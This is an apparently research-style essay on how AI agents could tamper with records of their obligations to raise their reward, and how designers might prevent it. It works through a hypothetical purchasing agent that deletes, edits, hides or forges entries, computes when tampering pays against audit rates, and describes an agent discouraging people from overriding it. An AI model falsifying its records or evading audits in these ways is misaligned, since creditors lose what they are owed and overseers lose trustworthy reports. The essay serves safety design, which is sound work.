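# How AI agents could tamper with the records of their obligations, and how to prevent it

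## Obligation records and how an agent's reward comes to depend on them

An obligation record is the set of stored entries that show what an AI agent owes other people and what it has done about it. The agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools, read the results and act again. An agent that orders supplies or answers colleagues in a shared channel makes promises, many of which fall due long after the conversation ends. By then, the agent can often learn of the promise only from the stored entry. If the agent's reward also depends on that entry, changing the entry can be an easier way to earn the reward than keeping the promise.

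### What an obligation is, and how it ends

The vocabulary comes from research on systems of many interacting agents. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment by a debtor, a creditor, the group in whose context it exists, and a condition that the debtor must bring about. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) makes the commitment conditional, so the debtor will bring about *u* if *r* holds. For language-model agents, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) represents a commitment as ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, meaning that agent A owes creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds. The formula omits the group, and the agent operator's policy takes over its role.

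An obligation has an agent, a creditor, a condition and an action. Suppose a purchasing agent tells the lab manager, "Once you've finalized the specification, I'll get three quotes for the centrifuge." The lab manager is the creditor, the condition is that she finalizes the specification, and the action is getting three quotes.

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) presents the life of such a commitment as a state diagram. The promise creates a conditional obligation, which does not yet require the agent to do anything. When the lab manager fixes the specification, the obligation becomes due, or "detached", and the agent discharges it by getting the quotes. If the condition fails, the obligation expires and nobody has done anything wrong. An agent that cancels the obligation breaches it if it is already due, but only terminates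 it if it is still conditional.

Release also ends an agent's obligation, but without counting as success or failure. In Singh's scheme, it comes from the creditor or the surrounding group. Singh observes that a debtor can create or cancel a commitment just by saying the right words, but usually cannot discharge one that way. An agent that promised quotes discharges the promise only by providing them, and a line reading "done" is a report that may be false.

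In the 1999 paper, delegating an action moves the role of debtor to a new agent, but the slides for Singh's 2019 course, *Service-Oriented Computing*, add that the original debtor remains ultimately responsible. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into a protocol for language-model agents. The agent that delegates must keep monitoring the work and check the evidence of completion before it closes the commitment. A purchasing agent that delegates the quotes to a second agent therefore still has that commitment on its own list.

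### Why the agent depends on stored entries

An episode is one run of the agent, scored on its own. Only stored records carry over to the next run, because a language model acts on the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once, and each run starts with a new window. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying of its own agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

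The harness is the software that runs the model, calls its tools and usually writes its logs. A harness can also clear the model's context in the middle of a job. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness that did this because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up tasks too soon as it neared its context limit.

Depending on the design, the state an agent keeps between sessions may be a folder of memory files, a task list, a log or a database. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state across tasks, counts task ledgers, permissions, standing commitments and records of where information came from as part of this state, alongside the memory that most research focuses on. Some designs give the agent full control of this state. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, the model can create, read, update and delete the files that persist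 between sessions.

An agent may not see a stored entry in its next episode. *OfficeTown* (2026), a simulated organisation staffed by agents, stores commitments separately from the conversation but loads only selected records into each turn, by default at most eight active commitments, so the agent wouldn't see a ninth. Agents also make promises that they never store. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise "anchored" only if, in the same turn, the agent calls a tool that can make it real. For a promise about a later session, such as "I'll remember that next time", that tool call is a write to memory, without which the agent has no record of the promise in the next episode.

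None of this ends the obligation. On Singh's account, a commitment's status depends on facts in the world, not on any agent's mental state. The lab manager still expects her quotes whether or not a file mentions them, and a missing entry is not one of the ways a commitment can end in the life cycle. *OfficeTown* includes a limited version of this distinction, since clearing a reminder there does not mark the promised work as complete.

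There are thus two lists, the obligations that are really pending and the ones that the record shows as pending. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, who studied whether agents carry out what a human has approved, give a compact formula for the real list:

P = A \ done

Here A is the set of actions that the latest decision authorises, "done" is the set of actions with evidence of completion, and P is the set of actions in A that are not in "done". A record holds its own versions of A and "done", so an agent that can write to either can shorten the recorded list of outstanding actions without doing any of them.

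### Reward and reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that training pushes the agent to increase, by making actions that lead to high reward more likely in later runs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. The reward process is everything that produces the observed reward: the scoring rule, the data that feeds it, and the people or models who judge the work or revise the rule. For the purchasing agent, the intended reward depends on whether the lab manager got her quotes, while the observed reward may depend on a record entry about them.

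Reward tampering is improper influence by an agent on the process that determines its reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, though the designers want only diamonds there. Each type of object has a weight that sets its reward, and the agent can flip that weight between −1 and +1 by stepping on certain squares. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both weights to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. Tampering with an obligation record differs from this example because it mostly changes the information that the scoring rule receives, rather than the rule itself.

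Everitt and colleagues exclude "gaming" from their definition of tampering. Suppose the rule rewards an agent for every creditor who gets a reply by Friday. An agent that sends the lab manager an empty "looking into it" has gamed the rule. The reply exists, the entry about it is true, and the rule works as written. An agent that enters a reply it never sent has tampered. Better wording, such as rewarding quotes instead of replies, would stop the first agent but not the second, which could just as easily enter three quotes that don't exist.

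This kind of tampering doesn't require an elaborate plan. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. They judged in 2021 that most agents lacked the capability for serious tampering. That judgment offers little reassurance about obligation records, because a command that deletes a line in a text file may be enough to tamper with one.

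### Three routes from the record to the reward

An agent's reward depends most directly on obligation records when software calculates a score from them automatically. Software that works out the state of a commitment from stored events has existed for years. *Tosca* (2017) describes Cupid, a language for this purpose, using the example of a merchant and a customer. The merchant's quote creates a commitment, which becomes due if the customer pays within ten time units of the quote. The merchant then discharges the commitment by shipping within five time units of the payment, and otherwise violates it. *Tosca*'s example attaches no reward to these states, but a designer could add one line of code that subtracts a penalty for each violation. If the merchant's agent can write a shipping event into the database, the commitment will count as discharged even if the goods haven't shipped.

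The reward can also depend on the record through a judge, a person or another model that reads the record at the end of the episode and grades the agent. Judges can notice what a script would miss, such as a suspiciously convenient deadline, but how much they catch depends largely on what else they see. A judge that sees only the record can question a strange entry but is unlikely to notice a missing one. Tang and colleagues gave their judge model the agent's tool calls along with its reply, so that it could tell whether an agent that said "Reminder set" had set a reminder. Deng and colleagues used no model as judge and checked each action against the state of the business system.

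The last way an agent's reward can come to depend on the record is through the agent's own reading of it. Designers could easily overlook this because it can happen even if no scorer looks at the record. Honouring an old promise takes effort that the agent could spend on new, rewarded work. If the promise is missing from the record, the agent in the next episode spends that effort on the new work and collects the reward for it.

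Experiments by Wei and colleagues show that ledger entries can strongly influence behaviour. They gave each of five models a ledger that it maintained itself and saw again after every message. Without the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out promises from which it had been validly released in 67% of runs; with the ledger, it did so in 6%. But the models also followed wrong entries. When a ledger recorded a release by someone with no right to give one, the model tended to drop the promise. In Gemma-4-12B, the rate of such wrongful drops, after subtracting ordinary forgetting, rose from 11% to 55%. Llama-3.1-8B was less responsive and often acted against its own ledger. No reward depended on the entries or the models' actions, so the experiments are evidence that entries govern actions, but they did not test whether a model would falsify entries for gain.

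### The purchasing agent and the four kinds of tampering

In a hypothetical case, an office purchasing agent works in weekly episodes. On Monday it loads a file of open obligations. On Friday a script computes its reward from the new orders it has placed, with a penalty for every entry in the file that is due and unmet. The agent can write to all of its own files. This Monday it inherits five obligations, and the conditions for all five already hold.

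| Creditor | Condition | Action | Cost to honour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front desk | The supplier confirms dispatch of the printer | Pass on the delivery date | 1 |
| Finance clerk | The supplier issues the paper invoice | File it under the right order | 1 |
| Designer | The courier's label arrives | Return the faulty chair and claim the refund | 2 |
| Lab manager | She fixes the specification | Get three quotes for a centrifuge | 4 |
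| Office manager | The old coffee contract lapses | Negotiate a new one | 6 |

If the agent honours every obligation, it gives up 14 units of reward that it would have earned by putting the same effort into new orders. The agent can also make that amount look smaller by changing the record, and there are four kinds of change to consider.

An agent can edit an obligation by leaving the entry in the record but changing its terms. For example, it could move the deadline for the centrifuge quotes from this Friday to the end of next quarter, so that the script finds no missed deadline on Friday. It could also change "three quotes" to "one quote".

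If an agent deletes the line about the coffee contract, the script has no penalty to apply, and the agent has no reason to call the supplier in next Monday's episode. Unless another copy exists, the office manager's memory may be the only remaining evidence.

An agent can hide an entry by moving it, unchanged, to a place the next episode will not load, such as an archive folder. A person who searched the whole disk would still find it. Hiding the entry can also raise the current week's reward if the Friday script reads the same file as the agent. In a design with a cap like *OfficeTown*'s, an agent might get the same effect by filling the eight places with trivia, though that depends on how the harness picks entries to load.

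Forging means adding a false entry to the record. The agent might enter a false discharge ("three quotes sent to the lab manager") or a false release ("lab manager no longer needs the centrifuge"). It might also invent an easy obligation, such as a promise to send the front desk a supplier list that it has already sent, and mark it as met. An invented obligation earns reward only if the score gives credit for obligations met, whereas a false discharge or release helps the agent whenever the score penalises missed obligations.

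The five real creditors are owed the same things throughout, but Deng and colleagues' formula helps to show what each change does to the record. Deletion, hiding and a false release all shrink the recorded version of A, while a false discharge enlarges the recorded version of "done". An edited deadline leaves the obligation on the list but changes when it counts against the agent. An invented obligation enlarges both sets, so a score based only on what remains pending would not change.

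### Forgetting and accidental loss

An unmet obligation is weak evidence of tampering, because the agent may have forgotten to act on an entry that is still present and correct. Wei and colleagues separate forgetting from wrongful release by measuring how often each model drops a promise that nobody has cancelled, and subtracting that rate. A false entry doesn't prove a motive either. When they gave the models no rule about who may release a promise, the ledgers recorded a release on the word of someone without the right to give it in 42% to 85% of runs, depending on the model, even though the models were not rewarded for this.

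The harness can also lose an obligation on its own. In tests by Deng and colleagues, CrewAI, a framework for building agents, stored human approvals correctly but failed to put 336 of 672 approved actions back on the schedule after a pause. The approvals and the business data survived, but the software no longer treated the work as pending. When the researchers repaired the scheduling code, CrewAI scheduled all 672 actions.

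Omissions from summaries are harder to classify. When a long context fills up, many harnesses have a model condense it, and the agent no longer sees any obligation that the summary omits. If a separate component writes the summary and gains nothing from the omission, the loss is accidental. But the agent often writes its own summary. If its reward then rises whenever a burdensome promise is left out, training can reinforce the omission even if the model never sets out to cheat. It seems right to treat the resulting habit as tampering by deletion, because the agent can cause the loss and the loss raises its reward, which satisfies both of Everitt and colleagues' conditions.

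We can't tell from a single lost entry which of these has happened, but a pattern over many episodes is better evidence. If the coffee contract keeps disappearing from the purchasing agent's summaries while the one-unit errands remain, accident becomes a poor explanation. It is still possible, because costly obligations also tend to take more words to describe and may be harder to condense.

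## Working out which changes to the record would raise the reward

The changes that would raise an agent's reward depend on the scoring rule, and a designer can work them out on paper before choosing any safeguard. Under one quite natural rule, the agent gains most by adding entries rather than deleting them.

### Three scoring rules for the same five obligations

The purchasing agent inherits five obligations that would take 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6 units of effort to honour. Suppose each change to an entry costs it 0.5 units, for the effort of opening the file and rewriting a line. These numbers are an illustration that keeps the sums easy, and nobody has measured them for a real agent. Friday's script might score the file by any of these rules:

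- The penalty rule subtracts 3 for every entry that is due and still open.
- The bonus rule adds 3 for every entry marked as discharged.
- The fraction rule pays 15 times the share of entries marked as discharged.

The three rules favour different plans only when the agent can change the file. If the agent leaves the file alone, honouring one more obligation raises the score by 3 under every rule, so the best plan is to honour the three obligations that take less than 3 points of effort and leave the centrifuge quotes and the coffee contract undone. After subtracting effort, that plan scores −10 under the penalty rule and 5 under the other two.

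| What the agent does | Penalty rule | Bonus rule | Fraction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours the three cheapest, leaves two open | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| Honours all five | −14 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes all five | −2.5 | −2.5 | undefined |
| Deletes the two costliest, honours the rest | −5 | 4 | 10 |
| Deletes four, honours a one-unit errand | −3 | 0 | 12 |
| Falsely marks all five as discharged | −2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
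| Honours the three cheapest, invents ten discharged entries | −15 | 30 | 4 |

Under the penalty rule, deleting all five entries subtracts 2.5 from the reward and leaves nothing to penalise, so the total is 7.5 higher than under the best honest plan. Deleting the entry for even a one-unit errand raises the reward, since a deletion subtracts half as much as doing the errand. Editing a deadline, hiding an entry or forging a discharge would also subtract 0.5 and avoid the same penalty.

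Under the bonus rule, the agent gains nothing by deleting an entry, because a missing entry can't earn a bonus. Falsely marking an obligation as discharged nets 2.5, while honouring even the least demanding obligation nets only 2. The agent can also invent any number of entries and mark them as discharged, netting 2.5 for each. An auditor who checked only for missing entries would miss both kinds of tampering.

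Because the reward depends on the fraction of entries discharged, the agent can raise it by shortening the list. Deleting the two costliest entries and honouring the other three scores 10, compared with 5 for acting honestly. Deleting four and honouring a single errand scores 12, because one discharge out of one earns the full 15. Falsely marking all five as discharged would score slightly more, at 12.5, but a creditor could contradict each of those entries, whereas deleting four and honouring one leaves only true entries in the file.

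The fraction rule can also reward the agent for deleting everything. The script would then have to divide zero by zero, and if the programmer handled that case by giving an empty list full marks, the agent would receive 12.5 for an empty file.

### How detection and fines change the sums

Now suppose that each deletion under the penalty rule comes to light with probability *p*, which depends largely on who else holds a copy of the record, and that the agent then pays a fine of 10. An honest agent loses something on every obligation anyway. It loses the effort *c* if it honours the obligation and the penalty *L* if it doesn't, so it picks the smaller. Deleting the entry costs 0.5 plus an expected fine of 10*p*. Deletion therefore stops paying once

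p > (min(c, L) − 0.5) / 10

| Obligation | Effort to honour | Threshold with a penalty of 3 | Threshold with a penalty of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date for the front desk | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Invoice for the finance clerk | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Chair return for the designer | 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Quotes for the lab manager | 4 | 25% | 35% |
| Coffee contract for the office manager | 6 | 25% | 55% |

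With a penalty of 3, no deletion raises the expected reward once *p* exceeds 25%. The designer may still dislike the result, since the honest agent leaves the quotes and the coffee contract undone. Raising the penalty to 7 makes all five obligations worth honouring, but it also raises the threshold to 55%, because an honest agent now loses 6 on the coffee contract instead of 3, so deleting that entry saves more.

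Suppose the real detection rate is 30%. With a penalty of 3, the agent honours three obligations and leaves two open, where anyone who reads the file can see them. With a penalty of 7, it honours the same three and deletes the other two, at an expected loss of 3.5 each. The higher penalty secures no extra quotes or contracts, and it leads the agent to remove the evidence that two obligations went unmet. Stronger penalties for breach therefore require better protection of the record, and a designer who can't provide it may be better off with the weaker penalty.

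The thresholds also depend on how the fine works. Suppose one audit covers the whole file and the fine is a flat 10 however many entries are missing. Deleting all five entries gains the agent 7.5 before any fine, so it deletes them unless the chance of detection exceeds 75%. With the penalty at 7, the gain is 11.5, and even certain detection doesn't deter the agent. Fining each missing entry separately avoids this. The thresholds fall further if the auditor also restores the missing entry and applies the penalty it would have carried. They are then about 19% with a penalty of 3 and 32% with a penalty of 7, so the larger penalty still requires a higher detection rate.

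In theory, a larger fine can make up for weak detection. A fine of 22 per entry would lower the threshold from 55% to 25%. But a harness can also lose obligations, as CrewAI did, and a large fine would then punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

The same formula gives the same thresholds for false discharges under the bonus rule as for deletions with a penalty of 3. Above 25%, invented entries no longer raise the reward, provided that the audit covers them.

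### From a sum on paper to behaviour

These sums show that an incentive exists, but an agent may not act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines three terms that help separate the two. An incentive is "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. It is "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. The tables above show only that incentives to tamper are present.

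Recent work on language models suggests that the remaining steps vary by model and by the form of the incentive. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) looked at models choosing between sending a query and working locally, and tested separately whether they understood a private payoff and whether they acted on it. Sol and Nemotron followed the payoff boundary throughout. Muse and Fable understood the payoffs almost perfectly but were still more inclined to query. A threshold of 25% might therefore predict one model's behavior quite well and another's badly.

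Threatening an agent with a fine in its system prompt may not deter it from tampering. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that verbal incentives such as "you are graded on accuracy" didn't change models' behaviour in any of the four tasks that tested them. The paper contrasts these with binding incentives, such as an expected penalty that is included in the payoff of a bargaining task. If the finding carries over to obligation records, a fine of 10 would have to be subtracted from the reward during training, or included in the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, to deter tampering.

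### Which episode has the incentive

An incentive to change an entry arises in the episode whose score counts the obligation. Suppose the agent promises in week one to negotiate a new coffee contract once the old one lapses, which happens in week five. Under the penalty rule, the entry could first lower a score in week five, so the week-five agent gains by deleting it and the week-one agent doesn't.

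Everitt and colleagues give a general test for such incentives. They draw the causal links between an agent's actions, the state of the world and the reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. What the agent writes in week one can affect the week-five file, but no path leads from that file to the week-one score, so that score gives the agent no incentive to influence the file. A path shows only that there could be an incentive, and the designer still needs calculations like those above to find out how large it is.

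A small change to the script would remove this protection. If the script penalised every open entry, whether due or not, leaving the coffee promise open would lower the week-one score. The agent would then gain by deleting the promise that week or by never writing it down. A designer might well add such a penalty, for example to discourage a backlog.

Even without that penalty, the week-one agent has a reason not to record the promise. Writing the entry takes effort, perhaps another 0.5, and earns it nothing, because the entry only burdens a later episode. If the promise also pleased the office manager, and her approval counts towards the week-one score, the agent collects reward for making the promise and saves the effort of recording it. The obligation is then missing from the file, even though nobody has written a false entry or deleted anything.

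Even when no script reads the file, deleting the coffee entry in week four frees 6 units of effort for new orders in week five. An agent would learn to delete entries for this reason only if training ever credits its actions in one week with the reward from the next.

Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023) explains why scoring each week separately might not settle that. In his terms, an "intuitive" episode is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation, at the end of which the designer gives a reward. The "incentivized" episode is the span of time over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. For a training run from January to July, that span can't exceed six months, and it may be far shorter. The purchasing agent's week is an intuitive episode, but the agent's designer still has to find out whether the incentivized episode is also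 a week.

### A small experiment from 2020

Krueger and colleagues built a very simple test of whether a learner that should care only about the present will invest in its own future. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its previous move. At every step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on what it did one step earlier:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
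| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. A purchasing agent that spends 0.5 this week to delete a one-unit errand from next week's list faces the same trade. "Cooperation" is therefore the worrying behaviour here, because the agent gives up present reward to improve the situation a later episode inherits. The researchers set the discount factor, the weight that learning gives to future reward, to zero. An agent that learns as intended should then always defect, even though its reward per step would be 0 under constant cooperation and is −1/2 under constant defection.

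Ordinary training passed the test using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that strengthens actions in proportion to the reward that follows them. A benefit carried over from the previous step raises the reward of whichever action comes next, so on average it favours neither action. Carlsmith wondered whether an episode that turned out better than expected might reinforce whatever policy had led to it. The averaging argument suggests that it shouldn't under plain policy gradients, and the baseline runs are consistent with this.

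Adding population-based training changed the outcome. In this method, many learners train side by side, and at regular intervals copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth. The rewards and the zero discount stayed the same, yet the agents often learned to cooperate when populations were large and intervals were short. This can happen because, under the payoff table, a learner that switches from cooperating to defecting gets 1/2 for one step and then drops to −1/2, below the steady 0 of the cooperators around it. The selection step is then likely to overwrite it.

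Krueger and colleagues traced the effect to two causes and ran a control experiment for each. First, selection can act over a longer period than the individual learner does. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward of the last several steps, cooperation appeared only if that loop covered more than one step. Second, cooperation is correlated over time. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it is probably receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. An algorithm that only averages the rewards it has seen for each action can wrongly credit this benefit to cooperating now.

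Q-learning with a zero discount keeps such averages, and it failed the test in 10 of 30 runs, without a population or outer loop. In the failing runs that the researchers plotted, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time, and this persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. To produce these failures, the researchers had to give the agent an artificial memory of defection going badly and set the initial state to "cooperate". Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect.

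Few designers would train a purchasing agent with this form of Q-learning, so the population result matters more. A team that runs several versions of its agent for three months and keeps the one with the highest total is selecting across many episodes, even if each training update covers only a single week. A version that happens to clear burdensome entries out of the file for its successors has an advantage. Carlsmith notes that such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent does. That seems right for a team comparing five versions by hand, but it is less reassuring for an automated search over thousands of prompts or memory policies, because larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more common in the experiment.

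The researchers also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of the previous one's investment. Cooperation fell almost to the level of ordinary training, although it still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. No Q-learning run with swapping ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

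Swapping was much less effective in a simulation of news recommendation, where recommenders could improve their accuracy by predicting readers' clicks better or by changing who the readers were and what they liked. Population-based training made the readership and its interests change faster, and swapping had no significant effect on this. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment diverge and begin to require different behaviour. Different offices' files would diverge in the same way, and an agent that received another office's file would owe quotes to people whose specifications it had never seen. Swapping could still work in training on simulated offices, where a designer can keep the copies alike.

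In the news simulation, the extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. So if a weak agent leaves next week's entries alone in testing, that is poor evidence that a stronger agent trained the same way will too.

### Does per-episode training work for language models?

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method that optimises each step only for its own reward and an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the step will be later. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. If each week of the purchasing agent's work counts as one step, the theorem implies that the week-four agent has no incentive to tidy up the week-five file.

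The result depends on where the overseer's estimate comes from. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step cheating can return if approval depends on how things turned out. Suppose the office manager waits to grade week four until she has seen week five's results. A deletion in week four then raises that week's grade by making week five look productive, so the agent again has an incentive to delete, even though the designer still scores each week separately.

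A zero incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because a model can have habits it learned elsewhere. The agents in the 2020 experiment had no such habits, since the policy trained with REINFORCE was a single number. A language model's training text, however, includes a great deal about cooperation and about copies of itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 experiment with the language model Kimi K2.6, put the model in a prisoner's dilemma with an identical copy, where cooperating meant giving up one point so that the copy gained two. In a sample from the first training step, the model reasoned that its copy would make the same choice, and cooperated.

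Training then favored defection. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses, graded each by the points it would earn on average against the others, and reinforced it according to how far its grade exceeded the group's average. Defecting responses always score at or above that average, and cooperating ones at or below it. Training converged after 70 steps. When asked whether cooperating in such a dilemma is irrational, the model said yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

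This is encouraging for obligation records, because it shows training reducing a language model's willingness to give up reward to benefit another copy. Comparison within a group should also help, though the experiment didn't test this. If all 16 runs start from the same obligation file, deleting an entry in an earlier episode raises all their scores equally and so doesn't affect how they compare. But the other copy in the experiment acted at the same time, not a week later. The researchers also stress that they used a very simplified environment and designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe.

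*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a recent essay, is more doubtful that training removes such motives. It considers whether models that pursue reward for its own sake would care only about the current episode or about reward for every instance that shares their weights. The wider motive could come from pretraining, since texts tend to refer to an AI by its model name, as though all of its instances were one thing. Training on separate episodes would then remove the wider motive only if acting on it lowered the score of the current episode. The essay argues that current training seems to lack this pressure, because training episodes rarely interact. Its tentative estimate for near-future reward-seeking models is 55% that they care only about the current episode and 45% that they have the wider motive. The 45% includes 25 percentage points for models that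 also hide the motive to protect it from training.

Obligation records carry over between episodes, so tampering with them in one episode can raise the reward in the next. An agent that gives up 0.5 of this week's reward to clear next week's list scores lower this week, so training should weaken the habit. It will do so only slowly if weekly scores vary by far more than 0.5 for other reasons, as they probably would for an agent whose reward comes mainly from new orders.

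## Scoring the agent against the record as it stood before it acted

Training on separate episodes can weaken an agent's incentive to shorten next week's list, but it leaves the incentive to delete an entry that lowers this week's score. A designer can remove much of that incentive by computing the score from an earlier copy of the record, which the agent can't change. This reasoning comes from Everitt and colleagues, who analyze reward tampering by tracing the causal paths from an agent's actions to its reward.

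### Paths from action to reward

They draw these paths in a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have an instrumental reason to influence a circle only if that circle lies on a path from a decision to a reward.

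In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the reward at each step is

R = Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

The two Θs, or "reward parameters", are the weights that the agent can flip. The game starts with the weights the wrong way round, so that rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. The grid also contains a user, and both weights take their intended values when the agent visits the user's square. Two paths lead from the agent's first action to its next reward. One runs through the position of the stones, and this is the path the designers want the agent to use. The other runs through the weights, and an agent that uses it commits reward-function tampering.

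Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward-input tampering with another version of the game. The weights stay fixed, but the reward function receives a view of only four squares near the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, as if taping small pictures over a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The action now changes the camera, which changes the observation and therefore the reward.

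Language models sometimes score better on a corrupted observation than on the real task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models in a gridworld where reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered, and one square makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26, but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of real watering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with tampering, but it's weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, because the prompts didn't explain the goal or the reward and the model stayed far below the maximum observed reward of about 55.

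### What kind of thing an obligation record is

Part of an obligation record counts as a parameter, like the weights in the gridworld, because it determines which states of the world earn reward. The line "three quotes for the lab manager by Friday" makes a world with three quotes score better than a world with one. If the agent changes "three" to "one", both worlds earn the full score. On a literal reading, the whole record is an input, because Friday's script never changes and reads the file as data. But that reading would also make the gridworld's weights inputs, since they are stored numbers that fixed code reads.

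A "done" mark beside that line instead gives the script information about what has happened in the world, as the camera does in the gridworld, so a false mark is reward-input tampering. The same goes for a false note that the lab manager hasn't fixed her specification yet, which would make the obligation look as if it weren't due.

The agent is also meant to change the record. It has to write down new promises and report finished work, and creditors rely on what it writes. Making the whole file read-only would prevent tampering, but it would also prevent these updates.

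The right remedy depends on which of these roles is involved. Everitt and colleagues point out that anyone can query an implemented reward function with any input, but that the link between the world and that input is much harder to query. A designer can keep Monday's list of what the agent owes and use it on Friday to compute a score. But no copy of Monday's file can show whether the agent sent the quotes on Thursday. In Deng and colleagues' formula, an old copy protects A, the set of actions owed, but "done" has to be established from other evidence.

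### Judging the future by the present reward function

The remedy for reward-function tampering is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for programs that can rewrite their own code. An ordinary agent at step k chooses actions to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed from t = k+1 to m

where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step, and m is the last step. The modified agent maximises

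Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed from t = k+1 to m

The only difference is the subscript on Θ. Suppose that on Tuesday the purchasing agent considers deleting the coffee contract. It predicts that the file will no longer mention coffee on Friday, but it judges Friday's outcome by Tuesday's list, which includes coffee, so the deletion would take effort and gain nothing.

The list may still change for other reasons, in which case the agent pursues different aims at different times. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and describe two kinds of agent that handle it differently.

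A "TI-considering" agent takes the change into account when it plans. Any effort it later spends on a new obligation is wasted by the standard of Tuesday's list, so it has an incentive to keep the list as it is. In the gridworld, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. In the office, it would usefully protect the file from accidental deletion, but it might also leave a message unread in case the message contained a new request. It would have a reason to suppress a proper release from the coffee contract too, because the contract still earns reward by Tuesday's list and a release would stop the agent from working on it.

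This resistance could be hard to notice. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal has an incentive to make people less likely to override it, and that it can do this without harming anyone. For example, a purchasing agent might just mention to the lab manager how busy it is, so that she never asks for anything new.

A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though Tuesday's list will govern the whole week. It has no incentive to influence later lists, so it neither tampers with the record nor protects it. In the gridworld it doesn't avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds as the designers intended. In the office it would accept new obligations and releases as they came, but it wouldn't make a backup even if it knew a bug was about to wipe the file.

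Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. Offices produce new promises and releases every week, so the TI-ignoring design seems better for obligation records, with other software making the backups. However, the designer may not get to choose, because the learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results. The paper cites earlier analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally be TI-considering. Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will always take the best next action, may naturally be TI-ignoring.

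### Three assumptions, and why privacy fails

The results above depend on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, so it can't directly affect the state of the world.
- It is uninformative, so it tells the agent nothing about how the world will develop.
- It is state-based, so the reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world then, and not on which reward function is in force at that moment.

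The result for TI-considering agents requires all three, while the result for TI-ignoring agents requires only privacy and state-based rewards.

Creditors read an obligation record and act on it. Suppose the lab manager can see the file and sends a reminder whenever her quotes look late, and answering her takes the agent 1 unit of effort. If the agent spends 0.5 units changing the deadline in the file to next quarter, she stops writing and the agent saves 0.5 units overall. Scoring the agent against the original deadline doesn't remove this gain, because the edit still changes what the lab manager does, which reduces the agent's workload and so raises its reward.

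An agent might also alter a public record to look reliable. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent could change a reward function that others can see to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. A purchasing agent might record a generous promise to a supplier, get better terms, and then ignore the promise if the scorer doesn't count the agent's own entries.

Creditors are the people most likely to notice a mistake in the record. Hiding it from them would restore privacy, but it seems better to show them a copy that the agent can't rewrite. They can then still act on the record, and the agent can't influence them by editing it.

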